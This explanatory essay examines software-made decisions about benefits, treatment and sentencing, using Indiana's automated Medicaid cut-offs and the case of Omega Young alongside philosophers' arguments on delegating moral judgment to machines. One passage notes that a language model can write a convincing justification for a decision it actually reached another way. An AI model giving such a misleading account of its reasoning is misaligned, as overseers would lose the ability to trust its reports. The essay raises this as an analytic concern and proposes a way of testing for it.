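# Machine decisions about people, and whether case-by-case moral deliberation can scale

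## What is being decided, and what deliberation involves

Governments, insurers, employers and courts use software to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, which treatment an insurer pays for, whom a firm interviews and who waits for trial in jail. An automated decision is one that software produces about a person, whether or not a human approves it afterwards. Facts alone settle some of these decisions, such as whether a form arrived by Friday. Many others are value-laden, meaning that the facts do not settle them because someone has to weigh one good or claim against another. People have traditionally made value-laden decisions by thinking about the particular person's situation. That takes time, and software now produces decisions far faster than people can look at them.

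### The case of Omega Young

Omega Young was fifty, lived alone in Evansville, Indiana, and had ovarian cancer that had spread to other organs. In the autumn of 2008 she got a letter telling her to recertify for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. She phoned her local office to say that she was in hospital and could not make the appointment, but the state cut off her benefits for "failure to cooperate". NPR's *'Automating Inequality'*, an interview with Virginia Eubanks about her book of the same name, gives this account. The Indianapolis Star's report from the time, which the blog Advance Indiana quoted in *More On Daniels' Welfare Privatization* (2009), attributes the cut-off to a botched round of "telephone tag" with welfare officials. Young lost her food stamps too. A staff member from a local council on ageing represented her at an appeal hearing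 in February, and the judge ruled in her favour. She died on 1 March 2009, the day before the state reinstated her benefits. The cut-off made her last months harder, though the Star did not suggest that it killed her.

An 80-year-old woman from Terre Haute lost a $97 monthly Medicaid payment because she did not call an eligibility hotline on a day when she was in hospital with heart failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011), and her case was not unusual.

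In *Sheila Perdue, et al. v. Anne W. Murphy, et al* (2010), the Indiana Court of Appeals described how the state's welfare system ran after Indiana contracted much of its administration to a group of companies that included IBM. In the counties that switched over, claimants no longer had their own caseworker. A computer scheduled the interview, and the agency sent a notice of the time. Anyone who missed the interview got a second notice and became ineligible for benefits if they then failed to rebook within a set period. The agency recorded each refusal under a three-digit reason code, and the letter to the claimant might explain the refusal only with the words attached to that code.

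A decision like this one involves four tasks: finding out the facts, applying a rule to them, noticing whether the rule suits the person's situation, and, if it does not, weighing what to do instead.

Even establishing the facts was difficult in Indiana. According to an estimate in the court record, about 1.2% of the documents claimants sent were never indexed to a file. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that brought the case, said that a claimant might have to supply as many as 20 to 30 documents and that one missing document was enough for a rejection. If losses were independent, someone who sent 25 documents would have had about a one in four chance of losing at least one. Losses probably cluster, so the true figure is likely lower. If NPR's account is right, the important fact in Young's case did at least reach the agency, because she had called to say where she was.

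Computers are good at applying the rule. A general rule is an instruction, fixed in advance, to treat everyone with certain listed features alike. This one listed a missed interview and a lapsed deadline, but not Young's reason for missing the interview.

Noticing that a rule fits a case badly means paying attention to something the rule leaves out. The interview requirement presumably exists to catch people who no longer qualify or who will not let the agency check. A patient on chemotherapy who has phoned to explain her absence gives no sign of being either. Similarly, Sheila Perdue, the named plaintiff in the court case, alleged that the agency's system booked her a telephone interview even though the agency knew she had a hearing impairment. Under the old arrangement, caseworkers were responsible for noticing such facts. They could usually consult the client's paper file, and their job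 included sorting out problems.

Even if someone had noticed, they would still have had to choose whether to rebook the interview, visit the hospital, renew the benefits for the time being and check later, or hold to the deadline. Young's case takes a few seconds to weigh. It is harder to decide about, say, a man who has missed three interviews for reasons nobody can verify. Giving him another chance uses staff time, may mean paying someone who does not qualify, and is a little unfair to claimants who struggled but still phoned on time. Reasonable officials will disagree about him. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2024) points out that logic, probability and strategic reasoning all have clean mathematical frameworks for a machine to work within, but moral reasoning has no broadly accepted one.

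Case-by-case deliberation means noticing and weighing the reasons present in one person's situation before deciding, with freedom to depart from the general rule. A moral dilemma is narrower. It is a choice in which every option sacrifices something that matters morally, so a serious objection remains whichever one a person takes. Deciding which of two patients gets the only kidney is a dilemma. Young's case was not, and it is a poor example of a machine failing at a hard moral question, because almost anyone who knew the facts would have given the same answer. The process gave nobody the job of asking for them. An exception for hospital stays would have covered Young, but not the nun who, according to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, lost her Medicaid because she was playing the organ on a holy day at the time of her interview. The Indianapolis Star article that reported this, which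 Media Dis-n-Dat reposted as *In Indiana, deaf woman denied welfare* (2010), adds that she had tried repeatedly to rebook. Rule-writers cannot list every good excuse beforehand, which is why Aristotle thought that general rules need a correction he called equity.

### Where values enter

The designers of Indiana's procedure made value judgments, even though the procedure consisted of dates, documents and codes, none of which looked like a moral judgment. The designers of statistical systems that predict how people will behave also make value judgments.

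One such judgment is what to predict or measure. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model meant to identify children at risk of abuse. Eubanks told NPR that the model relies on stand-ins for actual maltreatment, including whether people report a family again. She said that people report black and biracial families about three and a half times as often as white ones. A model that predicts reports will carry that difference into its scores, even if its predictions are accurate. In Indiana, contractors had a timeliness target, which counted a quick wrong denial as a success. The state alleged that contractors who had fallen behind would recommend denying an application to improve their timeliness figures, then tell the applicant to appeal. IBM blamed the backlog on volume, saying that the state had expected 4,200 applicants a month and got more than 10,000.

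The choice of data matters as much. A system that doesn't record why someone missed an interview treats a person who was in hospital the same as one who didn't bother to go. But adding data isn't neutral either. Conitzer describes kidney exchanges, in which software matches donors with patients, and asks whether the software should consider a patient's age, general health, dependants or criminal record. Someone has to decide, and either answer favours some patients over others.

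An agency also has to weigh the error of stopping payments to someone who qualifies against the error of continuing to pay someone who does not. No data can show how many mistakes of one kind are worth one of the other. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which the Indiana Court of Appeals relied on, the US Supreme Court held that the interest recipients and the state share in avoiding wrongful termination of benefits clearly outweighs the state's wish to hold down its costs.

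That weighting determines the numerical threshold for action. Suppose software estimates the probability *p* that a claimant no longer qualifies. Let *S* be the harm of stopping payments to someone who does qualify, and *P* the harm of paying someone who does not. Stopping payments has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *S*, and continuing them has an expected harm of *p* × *P*. Stopping therefore has the lower expected harm only when *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *P*). An official who thinks a wrongful stop is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment should set the threshold at 0.9, while one who thinks they are equally bad should set it at 0.5.

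In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 renewals, the software gives 100 people a probability of 0.95, another 100 people 0.7, 200 people 0.3 and the remaining 600 people 0.05. These estimates are exactly right on average.

| Stop payments above | Harm of a wrongful stop against a wrongful payment | People whose payments stop | Of these, people who qualify | People still paid who do not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
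| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 100 | 5 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 200 | 35 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 1 to 4 | 400 | 175 | 30 |

Every row uses the same software, with the same data and accuracy. A minister who wants to protect claimants will choose a threshold of 0.9, and one who wants to protect the budget will choose 0.2. Neither is making a factual mistake. Indiana's deadline for rebooking an interview was also a threshold of this kind, set in days instead of probabilities.

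The formula also hides differences between people, because it uses a single value of *S* for everybody. Losing Medicaid for two months is a nuisance to one person and a disaster for another who is in the middle of chemotherapy. Designers should, where they can, sort people into groups and give each group its own *S*, but the more finely they sort, the closer they come to looking at each case individually.

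### From advice to decision

Software can take over a little of this work or nearly all of it. In its most limited role, it only advises. Indiana's website had a screening tool that told applicants whether they might qualify, and IBM's *V-CAN User Guide* (2008), written for the community groups that helped people apply, warned that the result was not an official determination. With more automation, software or contractors prepare the case and an official approves it. With more still, software settles some cases alone and passes the rest to people. Indiana now renews Medicaid this way. Under the State of Indiana's *Medicaid PM 2200*, the eligibility system first looks for recent electronic data, and members qualify for automatic renewal if the data show they are still eligible. Automating only the favourable decisions is attractive because a mistake costs the state money but leaves the claimant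 covered.

In the most automated cases, software decides and acts with no human involvement, sometimes because none is possible. Conitzer's example is a self-driving car that must brake hard or swerve when an accident happens in front of it. Handing control back to a passenger who hasn't been watching the road would do little good.

Indiana's system in 2008 was nearer the middle than its reputation suggests. Contractors screened the applications, and state caseworkers made the official determination. Whether Young's was an automated decision depends on what the state caseworker contributed. It was automated if the caseworker only confirmed a missed interview and a lapsed deadline. Such approval also falls short of human review, in which a person with the power to change an automated decision examines it. Young eventually got human review from the appeal judge, which worked but came too late.

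It is hard to tell from Indiana's figures how much difference caseworkers make. The share of food stamp cases that the state wrongly closed or denied was below the national average until 2007. It rose to just over 13% in the 2008 fiscal year, more than double the year before. By 2010, after the state had cancelled IBM's contract, it had fallen to 4%, against 8.4% nationally. Welfare advocates told the Los Angeles Times that the return of caseworkers explained most of the recovery. That seems partly plausible, but the state had also changed who managed the contractors, and the earlier rise had coincided with a surge of applicants during IBM's contract. People also don't reliably notice problems. In the summer of 2026, an Indiana woman, Ellie Dahlkamp, found that the state had refused her Medicaid application four days before her documents were due. She told News From The States that staff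 had assumed she could not produce them in time.

In 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court held that the denial letters violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because they did not give people the precise reason for the refusal. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the ruling also allowed the agency to keep refusing food stamps to applicants who fail to cooperate, and did not require it to give Perdue a caseworker. Claimants therefore won the right to an explanation they could contest, but not the right to have someone think about their case before the refusal went out.

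### The question of time

Deliberating about each case takes time that agencies mostly don't have. Starting in 2025, Indiana's staff had to re-evaluate more than 1.8 million people on state assistance, and Medicaid enrolment fell by 343,000 in one year, according to Indiana Public Media's *The human cost of fighting fraud, ending emergency Medicaid* (2026). Those who left may largely be people who no longer qualified, or they may include many who, like Omega Young, lost coverage while still eligible. The only way to find out is to examine individual cases, because the total doesn't separate the two groups.

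Some people object to letting a machine make such decisions at all, however well it performs, but an agency that accepts the objection still has 1.8 million files and the same staff. Conitzer gives scale as one reason to expect automated moral decisions, since it is not reasonable to have a human make each decision when there are enough of them. He suggests that people periodically review a sample, and review more often where each decision matters more. Sampling should catch a bad rule, but it does much less for a person whom a mostly good rule fits badly, because she gets help only if her file is in the sample or someone already has a reason to pull it. The question is whether careful judgment of individual cases can reach people like her when automated systems produce decisions faster than anyone can examine them.

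## Deciding whether a machine may make the decision

Some people would keep certain decisions away from machines no matter how many cases are waiting. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued for this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had earlier written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated some of a therapist's conversation, and was disturbed by how much people read into it. He thought computers were capable of judging a court case or assessing a psychiatric patient, and might sometimes reach the correct decision, but he objected that they would always reach it on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept". Moor (1979) quotes the passage and replies to it in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*

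In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) saw no limit in principle to the intelligence a computer could reach. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because a computer learns from a different experience of the world than a person does. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders. Surgeons have to distance themselves from a patient while they cut, he wrote, but they should still see the patient as a whole person, and nobody should encourage patients to see themselves as objects. He believed that machine therapy would encourage this, a fear that researchers could test by studying patients.

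Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized the book's argument as two premises and a conclusion. The premises are that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because language cannot capture all of human experience. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied that people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous, as when they vote. He added that the argument, taken to its extreme, implies that the worst human decision-maker is better than the best program anyone could ever write. This is a serious problem for Weizenbaum, because claimants can't make sure that a wise person judges their case.

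### Moor's reply

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, began with what it means to make a decision. In a narrow sense, someone who picks any card from a pack has made one. In a broader sense, deciding includes investigating the options and weighing them. Moor thought computers already did this. Arthur Samuel's draughts program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula as it played more games. It eventually beat a champion.

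Moor argued that a machine can make decisions even though people gave it the power to do so. In his view, saying that people decide and merely use a computer to do so confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Voters give a president the power to make certain decisions, and the president still makes them. An agency can give that power to a machine in the same way, and it then gives up some control, even if it says it is only using a computer.

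Moor held that how well a computer performs a task is an empirical question, which nobody can settle by reflecting on the nature of computers. In 1979 he thought nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most intellectual tasks. They have since overtaken people at many of them, so he was right to leave the question open.

What counts as evidence depends on the decision. Some decisions have what Moor calls clear standards, meaning that anyone can tell whether they were correct. For example, a tipster with a long record of picking winning horses doesn't have to explain his picks. Other decisions, such as choosing a career or grading students, have fuzzy standards, which make it hard to classify them as correct or incorrect. Nobody can compile a clear record of results for these, so the reasons given for each decision matter more.

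He thought a computer could pass this kind of test too. MYCIN, a program with over 200 rules, recommended drugs for bacterial infections, and it could explain why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached its conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. That figure means little without knowing how often the same experts would have accepted an ordinary doctor's prescriptions.

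Most value-laden decisions fall towards the fuzzy end, so Moor's approach requires an agency to examine the machine's reasons. Indiana's system would have done badly, because its stated reason for cutting off Omega Young was "failure to cooperate", which nobody who knew about her phone call would have accepted. But reasons are weaker evidence now than they were in 1979. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had used, whereas a language model can write a good justification for a decision it reached in some other way. A tester can partly get round this by removing the stated reason from the file and seeing whether the decision changes.

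Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a community may treat its illnesses better than any of its members, and a computer that never catches infections may still be good at treating them. Weizenbaum also never made clear whether the unacceptable "bases" were the computer's inner workings or the reasons it could offer. A computer might conceivably support a ruling with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Moor conceded that this might never happen, but he thought it was possible, whereas Weizenbaum's "always and necessarily" implied that it was not.

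Moor was just as wary of people who trust computers too easily. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only identified the 20% of staff with the least seniority. Something similar happened in Indiana, where a computer could establish that someone had missed an interview but not that she was refusing to cooperate.

He then considered three maxims that sound sensible and rejected each as a general rule:

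- Computers should never make decisions that people want to make. It would be a pointless intrusion for a computer to decide which shoe someone puts on first. But if a computer made certain medical decisions far better than doctors, the lives saved would outweigh the doctors' wish to make them.
- Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Some work is so dull or dangerous that it may be worth accepting slightly worse decisions to spare people from doing it.
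- Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Suppose that computers drive more safely than people, and that accidents soar whenever passengers take over. It would then be better to stop passengers from taking over.

These counterexamples show only that the maxims have exceptions. The counterexample about overriding works because Moor stipulates that human intervention makes things worse. In Young's case, human intervention put things right. An agency should let its staff intervene unless it has good evidence that they do harm when they do so.

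### Whether people can keep the values for themselves

The one absolute limit Moor accepted was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or which of them take priority. His examples were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. People judge everything else by these goals, including how well a computer is doing, and a computer free to change them might put its own welfare above ours. Moor thought this still left computers plenty to decide, because people rarely change their basic goals.

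Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that nobody can enforce a limit on which decisions computers make, because of the nature of values and how they are bound up with those decisions. Loans are an example. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) suggests that they could be easy to automate, with software collecting the applicant's details, obtaining a credit report and deciding based on the credit score. But Susienka points out in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that a bank may care more about avoiding risky borrowers than about assessing risk accurately. Its software will then turn away some safe borrowers too, putting the bank's possible losses ahead of their interest in a fair assessment.

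Moor could answer that the bank chose this priority and the software merely applied it. That is a good answer when somebody did choose, but it works less well when the general priorities don't settle the case. A minister who sets the threshold for stopping benefits at 0.9, for example, has made a choice and can defend it. But while most people agree that sick claimants should keep their medical cover and that the state shouldn't pay people who don't qualify, they disagree about a man who has missed three interviews for reasons nobody can verify. A machine that decides his case also decides which of those two aims matters more in it.

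So Johnson seems right about hard cases, though her objection matters less in a case like Young's, where almost everyone would rank the values the same way. Moor's limit is still useful as a duty on the people in charge, who should set the weights themselves, write them down and check that the machine's decisions reflect them.

### Four further objections

Moor argues that a machine may decide if that serves our goals better than the alternatives. Four other arguments challenge this. For each, it helps to ask whether it would still hold if the machine decided as well as the best person, and whether it also counts against an official who has no time to think.

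Writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that machines cannot exercise moral judgment, because nobody can reduce it to a complete list of principles. John Danaher, who examined the argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, explains that they rely partly on John McDowell's claim that applying any moral code mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, however carefully the code is written. They also cite particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles at all.

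Even if this is true of morality, the argument also assumes that machines can only follow principles that somebody has spelled out. Danaher objects that a machine-learning system can infer its own principles from sample cases. Language models learn in roughly this way, and how well they judge moral questions is an empirical question. Conitzer thinks that learning from human decisions is perhaps the most promising approach for now, even though people's moral decisions are far from perfect.

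Purves and his two co-authors also considered whether a machine without moral judgment might still behave better than a person. Danaher illustrates this with a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgment but is slow and picks a wrong target 20% of the time. A machine with no grasp of moral reasons picks a wrong target 5% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, that is 200 wrong targets against 50. Purves and his co-authors reply that just war theory, the body of principles about when and how it is right to fight, requires combatants to act for the right reasons. This seems unlikely to matter more than 150 wrongly chosen targets. The reply is even weaker outside war, because a claimant who receives the benefit she is entitled to seldom needs the official to have had good motives.

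The claim about codes therefore depends on machines being less able, and it would fail if they performed well enough. It also applies to many officials. An Indiana caseworker who only matched a missed interview to a three-digit code exercised no more moral judgment than the computer did.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts. He follows it and sleeps well. Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam's thinking shallow, although nobody would object to his using an app to calculate compound interest or taking a mechanic's word about his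 car.

Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that anyone competent can do a calculation for someone else, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be about his own decision, not the app's reasoning. He can ask for advice, but its weight depends partly on the life of the person giving it. Someone who has faced a similar choice can stand behind her advice. A machine has no such life, and no face or voice that could show whether it was serious, so Sparrow thinks it can be neither wise nor foolish.

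More accurate software would not answer this objection, since Adam's app is already as good as the experts. Only a machine that could feel remorse might answer it, and Sparrow struggles to imagine one. However, the argument is hard to extend from a son to an agency. Adam can't hand his father's case to a colleague, but a welfare office can reassign a file whenever someone goes on leave. Young needed somebody to hear the facts and reverse the decision, which didn't require an appeal judge with hard-won wisdom. Sparrow's argument is most convincing for choices within families, and perhaps between doctors and their patients. It does count against hurried officials who, like Adam, approve whatever appears on the screen, because Sparrow thinks it reprehensible to settle a moral dilemma without taking it seriously.

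Susienka is more concerned with the person the decision affects. She relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. She argues that when a court imposes a life sentence or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, the person deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake in that particular life and takes responsibility for the judgment. She calls this bearing the moral weight, which a judge who merely reports a machine's conclusion does not do. Susienka thinks delegation also harms decision-makers, because they get less practice at moral judgment and may stop feeling responsible for their society.

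Her objection would remain even if human experts agreed with every decision the machine made. She also considers the reply that a machine would respect everyone equally by treating them alike, but answers that a defendant would still not have a judge who recognised him as an equal in a vulnerable position.

Many human decisions fail this demanding standard. Susienka herself says that people miss out on recognition when responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody feels it. An official with no time to read the files can hardly feel responsible for each decision. Her argument is a reason to employ people who have time for each case, which costs a lot more than adding a signature, but it gives little reason to prefer a rushed official to a machine. It's also unclear how much accuracy claimants would give up, or how much longer they would wait, to have a person decide, though an agency could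 ask them.

Susienka accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer one. She defends a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which. A letter ending someone's Medicaid in the middle of chemotherapy might well qualify, but an automatic renewal letter probably would not.

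The remaining objection is that nobody may be answerable for a machine's decision. Blog of the APA reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the warning that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". In 2004, Andreas Matthias described the problem more precisely and named it the responsibility gap. We normally blame people only for what they could control and foresee. A machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its makers nor its operators could have predicted, and there is no point in punishing the machine. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, makes the related point that when a moral agent harms someone, the victim can at least say that the agent wronged them.

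Greater accuracy would make the gap matter less often but wouldn't close it, because even an excellent system makes some mistakes. People can do a good deal to close it, though. Sparrow holds that if designers or users put a machine into situations they can't anticipate, one or both of them become responsible for whatever it does. The law can also make an agency liable for damages without finding anyone at fault, although this doesn't settle who deserves the blame.

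Officials and contractors can also create a responsibility gap without a learning machine, as they did in Indiana. If the caseworker who approved Young's cut-off could not have known about her call, disciplining the caseworker would have been possible but unfair. An agency can avoid much of this problem if, before the system starts, it names an official who is responsible for the system and has the power to switch it off.

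### The case for delegating

None of these objections shows that a person would decide better. Conitzer lists reasons why people might use machines for moral decisions anyway, but doesn't try to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. He had discussed speed, scale and complex optimisation in a 2020 paper on kidney exchange, written with Rachel Freedman and three others.

The need for speed is a reason to delegate decisions to a machine for cars and cyberattacks, but hardly ever for benefits, where nobody needs an answer within a second. It is also the most dangerous reason, because Conitzer sees no inherent limit to how bad the consequences could be when nobody has a chance to review the decision. Scale, meaning the number of cases to decide, is a reason that applies much better to a benefits agency, where staff can at least check a sample of the decisions.

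Complex optimisation is a reason to delegate when the moral question can't be separated from a calculation that people can't do. In a kidney exchange, finding the matching that gives the most transplants is computationally hard even before anyone weighs one patient's claim against another's. Software needs moral criteria even to draw up a good shortlist for a committee, because there are exponentially many possible matchings. Decisions about benefits are rarely like this, because one person's renewal doesn't usually depend on another's.

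A more widely applicable reason is that people judge badly when they are tired, ill or drunk, or have a personal stake in the outcome, and some take bribes. Nobody can bribe software, and an auditor can run the same file through it repeatedly, changing one detail each time. Biased data can make software unfair too, as Conitzer acknowledges, but such testing gives the agency a chance of finding out, and it is much harder to test a caseworker that way.

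This is a good reply to anyone who compares machines with an ideal official. But consistency is only worth having if the decisions are reasonably good. Indiana's rule about missed interviews consistently gave the wrong result for people in hospital. Conitzer also points out that people who can overrule the system can reintroduce their own biases, but without that power they can't correct its mistakes. He suggests that it might be possible to require a supermajority of human judges to overrule it. That might suit a dispute over how to allocate organs, but it would have been much too cumbersome for Young, whose case needed one person to make a phone call.

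Sometimes the only reason to use a machine is cost. Conitzer imagines a government health hotline on which a machine serves callers worse than a trained person would, but frees money for preventive health campaigns. The machine must then make a moral decision about which callers to put through to the few human staff. Saving money can be a respectable reason, as long as the agency admits that callers get worse service and can say what the savings will pay for.

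### Choices with no best answer

All these reasons assume that there is a better decision to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that there always is. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) explains her view with a choice between working as a musician, which offers more artistic pleasure, and working as an accountant, which offers more security. Suppose that neither job seems better overall. If they were equally good, raising the accountant's pay by $500 a year should make accountancy the better choice, yet many people would still be torn. Chang concludes that the jobs are neither equal nor unequal in the ordinary sense, and calls such options "on a par".

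But somebody who is torn between the jobs may just not know which is better, and an extra $500 may be too little to remove the doubt. If so, there is a right answer, and a machine that knew enough about the person might find it. The thought experiment alone doesn't show whether the jobs are on a par or the person just doesn't know which is better.

If Chang is right, people choosing between options that are on a par have to commit themselves to one, and in doing so they shape who they are. No amount of data or computing power would help a machine do this for them. Kozlovski grants that it would be easy to write an algorithm that picks one of the options, but someone who lets a machine choose gives up the chance to make that commitment. An official who picks at random because time is short gives it up too, and so does no better than the machine.

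Chang's view also affects the threshold for stopping benefits. Suppose it is equally defensible to call a wrongful stop anything from one to nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, so the threshold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. In the hypothetical batch of 1,000 renewals, the 100 people with a probability of 0.95 would lose their payments at any threshold in that range, and the 800 people at 0.3 or below would keep theirs. The choice of threshold matters only for the 100 people at 0.7. Better predictions might move some of them out of the range, but they can't determine where in the range the threshold should be.

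Somebody has to commit to a threshold, but that doesn't mean an official has to do so for every claimant. A musician decides how to live her own life, but an official decides what happens to someone else, and if each official made a personal commitment, two people in the same position could get different answers depending on the official. Kozlovski extends the idea of commitment to companies and whole societies, and a society can make its commitment once, in public, and let a machine apply it. Chang's view is therefore a better argument for keeping people in charge of the weights than for having them decide every case. It also strengthens Moor's limit. He worried that computers might choose values that don't serve us, but on Chang's view we would lose something even if we liked the values they chose.

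### Questions to answer before delegating

Moor thought that anyone who uses a computer to make decisions has a continuing duty to ask what it is competent to do, how anyone has shown this, and why it is better than a person in that situation. The later arguments add some further questions. Before delegating, an agency should be able to answer all of these:

1. What exactly will the machine decide? Establishing that someone missed an interview is a much smaller job than deciding that she refused to cooperate.
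2. How will anyone know whether it decides well? If there are clear right answers, the agency can check the machine's record. If there aren't, people need to examine its reasons, including in strange cases that the designers did not expect.
3. Who would decide otherwise? The fair comparison is with the staff the agency has or could afford, working at their real pace.
4. Who chose the trade-offs? Someone with the authority to choose them should have written them down and be willing to defend them in public.
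5. What could the person lose, and how quickly could the agency put a mistake right? A refund after six months is no use to someone who needed treatment in the first week.
6. If an official is going to take part, what will that official add? Someone without the time to read the file will probably contribute neither judgment nor recognition.
7. Who will answer for the mistakes, and can that person change or stop the system?

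Indiana's automatic Medicaid renewals do fairly well on these questions, because the task is narrow and staff can check the results against the eligibility rules. The decision to end Young's cover does badly on nearly all of them. A computer could safely have booked her interview, but that decision should have gone to somebody who could phone the hospital.

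## Choosing between a general rule and judgment of each case

An agency can apply a general rule to everyone, or it can weigh each case and depart from the rule where that seems right. This choice is separate from whether a person or a machine decides, since an official can follow a rule as mechanically as a computer does. Philosophers and judges were arguing about the choice long before computers existed.

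### Where general rules go wrong

In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how justice relates to equity, by which he means doing what is fair instead of insisting on the letter of the law. People praise equity but also think that the law is just, so if equity differs from justice, it seems that one of the two can't be good. He answers that equity is a kind of justice, and that it corrects the law where the law fails because it is general. Lawmakers have to speak in general terms about matters on which no general statement is always right, so they choose what holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in some. Aristotle doesn't blame them for this, because he thinks the difficulty comes from the variety of human affairs.

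When a case is an exception to a general law, Aristotle wants the judge to decide it as the lawmaker would have if present. He compares this to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

This gives officials less freedom than it may seem to, because they have to ask what the rule's author would have wanted, which may differ from what they would like to do. Equity is therefore better for correcting oversights than for settling disagreements about values. In Omega Young's case the answer is easy. But the author may have had no view about the man who missed three interviews, and if a committee wrote the rule, its members may have had different views.

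The philosopher Jonathan Dancy makes a more radical case against rules in *Moral Particularism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He accepts that a few true moral principles may exist but denies that moral thinking depends on them. His case rests on what he calls holism, the claim that a fact that is a reason for doing something in one case may be no reason in another, or may even be a reason against it. For example, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it, as a protest, if the law interferes in a part of private life that it should leave alone. Similarly, wiping someone's brow is considerate, but that doesn't count in its favour if he is sweating because he is torturing somebody.

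In a benefits office, the same fact can count for or against a claimant, depending on her circumstances. If she doesn't answer the phone, that is normally some evidence that she isn't cooperating. But if she is deaf, it is evidence that the agency should have contacted her another way, and a reason to give her more help.

One reply is to lengthen the rule so that it covers missed calls only from people who can hear. Dancy considers this reply using the example of promises. A promise is a reason to act unless the act is immoral, somebody extracted the promise by threats, and so on. He accepts that the list might become so long that nobody could think of a counterexample. But he points out that the absence of threats isn't itself a reason to keep a promise; it only allows the promise to be a reason. He sees no need for every reason to come with a complete list of such conditions.

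That may be right about the nature of reasons, but an agency can use any list of conditions that produces the right decisions, even if the list doesn't describe those reasons correctly. However, the people who write the list may not think of deaf claimants until one of them has lost her benefits.

In *Moral Particularism*, Hooker defends a kind of generalism that comes from W. D. Ross. On this view, some considerations, such as keeping a promise or harming someone, always count for an act or always count against it, but they have no fixed order of importance. Dancy had argued that pleasure can count against an act, since the pleasure of watching a hanging makes the hanging worse. Hooker suggests dividing pleasure into two kinds, so that sadistic pleasure always counts against an act and other pleasure always counts for it. Even if Dancy is wrong, the argument for looking closely at cases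 still holds, because someone has to decide which of Ross's considerations matter most in each case.

Even if Dancy is right, an agency may still need rules. Particularism is a theory about what makes actions right, and it describes how an ideally perceptive person would think. Hooker's summary of what draws people to particularism includes the concession that rules may suit people "without the time or intelligence to think", and many benefits staff lack the time.

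### Reasoning from settled cases

Casuistry is a more practical method of judging cases. A casuist starts with cases whose answers almost everyone accepts, then asks how a new case resembles them and how it differs. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), partly because of what they had seen at a US national commission on the ethics of medical research, which ran from 1974 to 1978. Jonsen was a member and Toulmin was a consultant. They reported that the commissioners, who came from different professions and religious backgrounds, mostly agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable but gave different reasons.

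This suggests that officials might agree about which claimants deserve an exception without sharing a moral theory. However, the commission's few members had years to talk to one another, and thousands of caseworkers might agree much less. An agency could test this cheaply by giving the same fifty files to several officials who don't confer. Agreement would not be enough, because a person who loses a benefit should get a reason she can contest. A casuist can give her one by naming the settled case used for comparison and the difference that counted against her.

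The commission's work supports the use of principles as well as casuistry. Congress had also told it to identify basic principles, and it produced three: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, argues that casuists rely on principles more than they admit. If one person will die without another's bone marrow, facts alone can't show that the second person ought to donate it. We also need a value premise, such as that people ought to save others in this way. Similarly, a settled case can guide a new one only if somebody has decided which of its features matter.

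Suppose an official takes Young's case as settled and compares it with that of the nun who was playing the organ at the time of her interview. Both women tried to resolve the problem with the agency. If Young deserved to keep her cover because she had tried to cooperate, so did the nun. But if Young deserved it because she was physically unable to attend, the nun's case is different. The official can't tell from the facts of the two cases which comparison to use.

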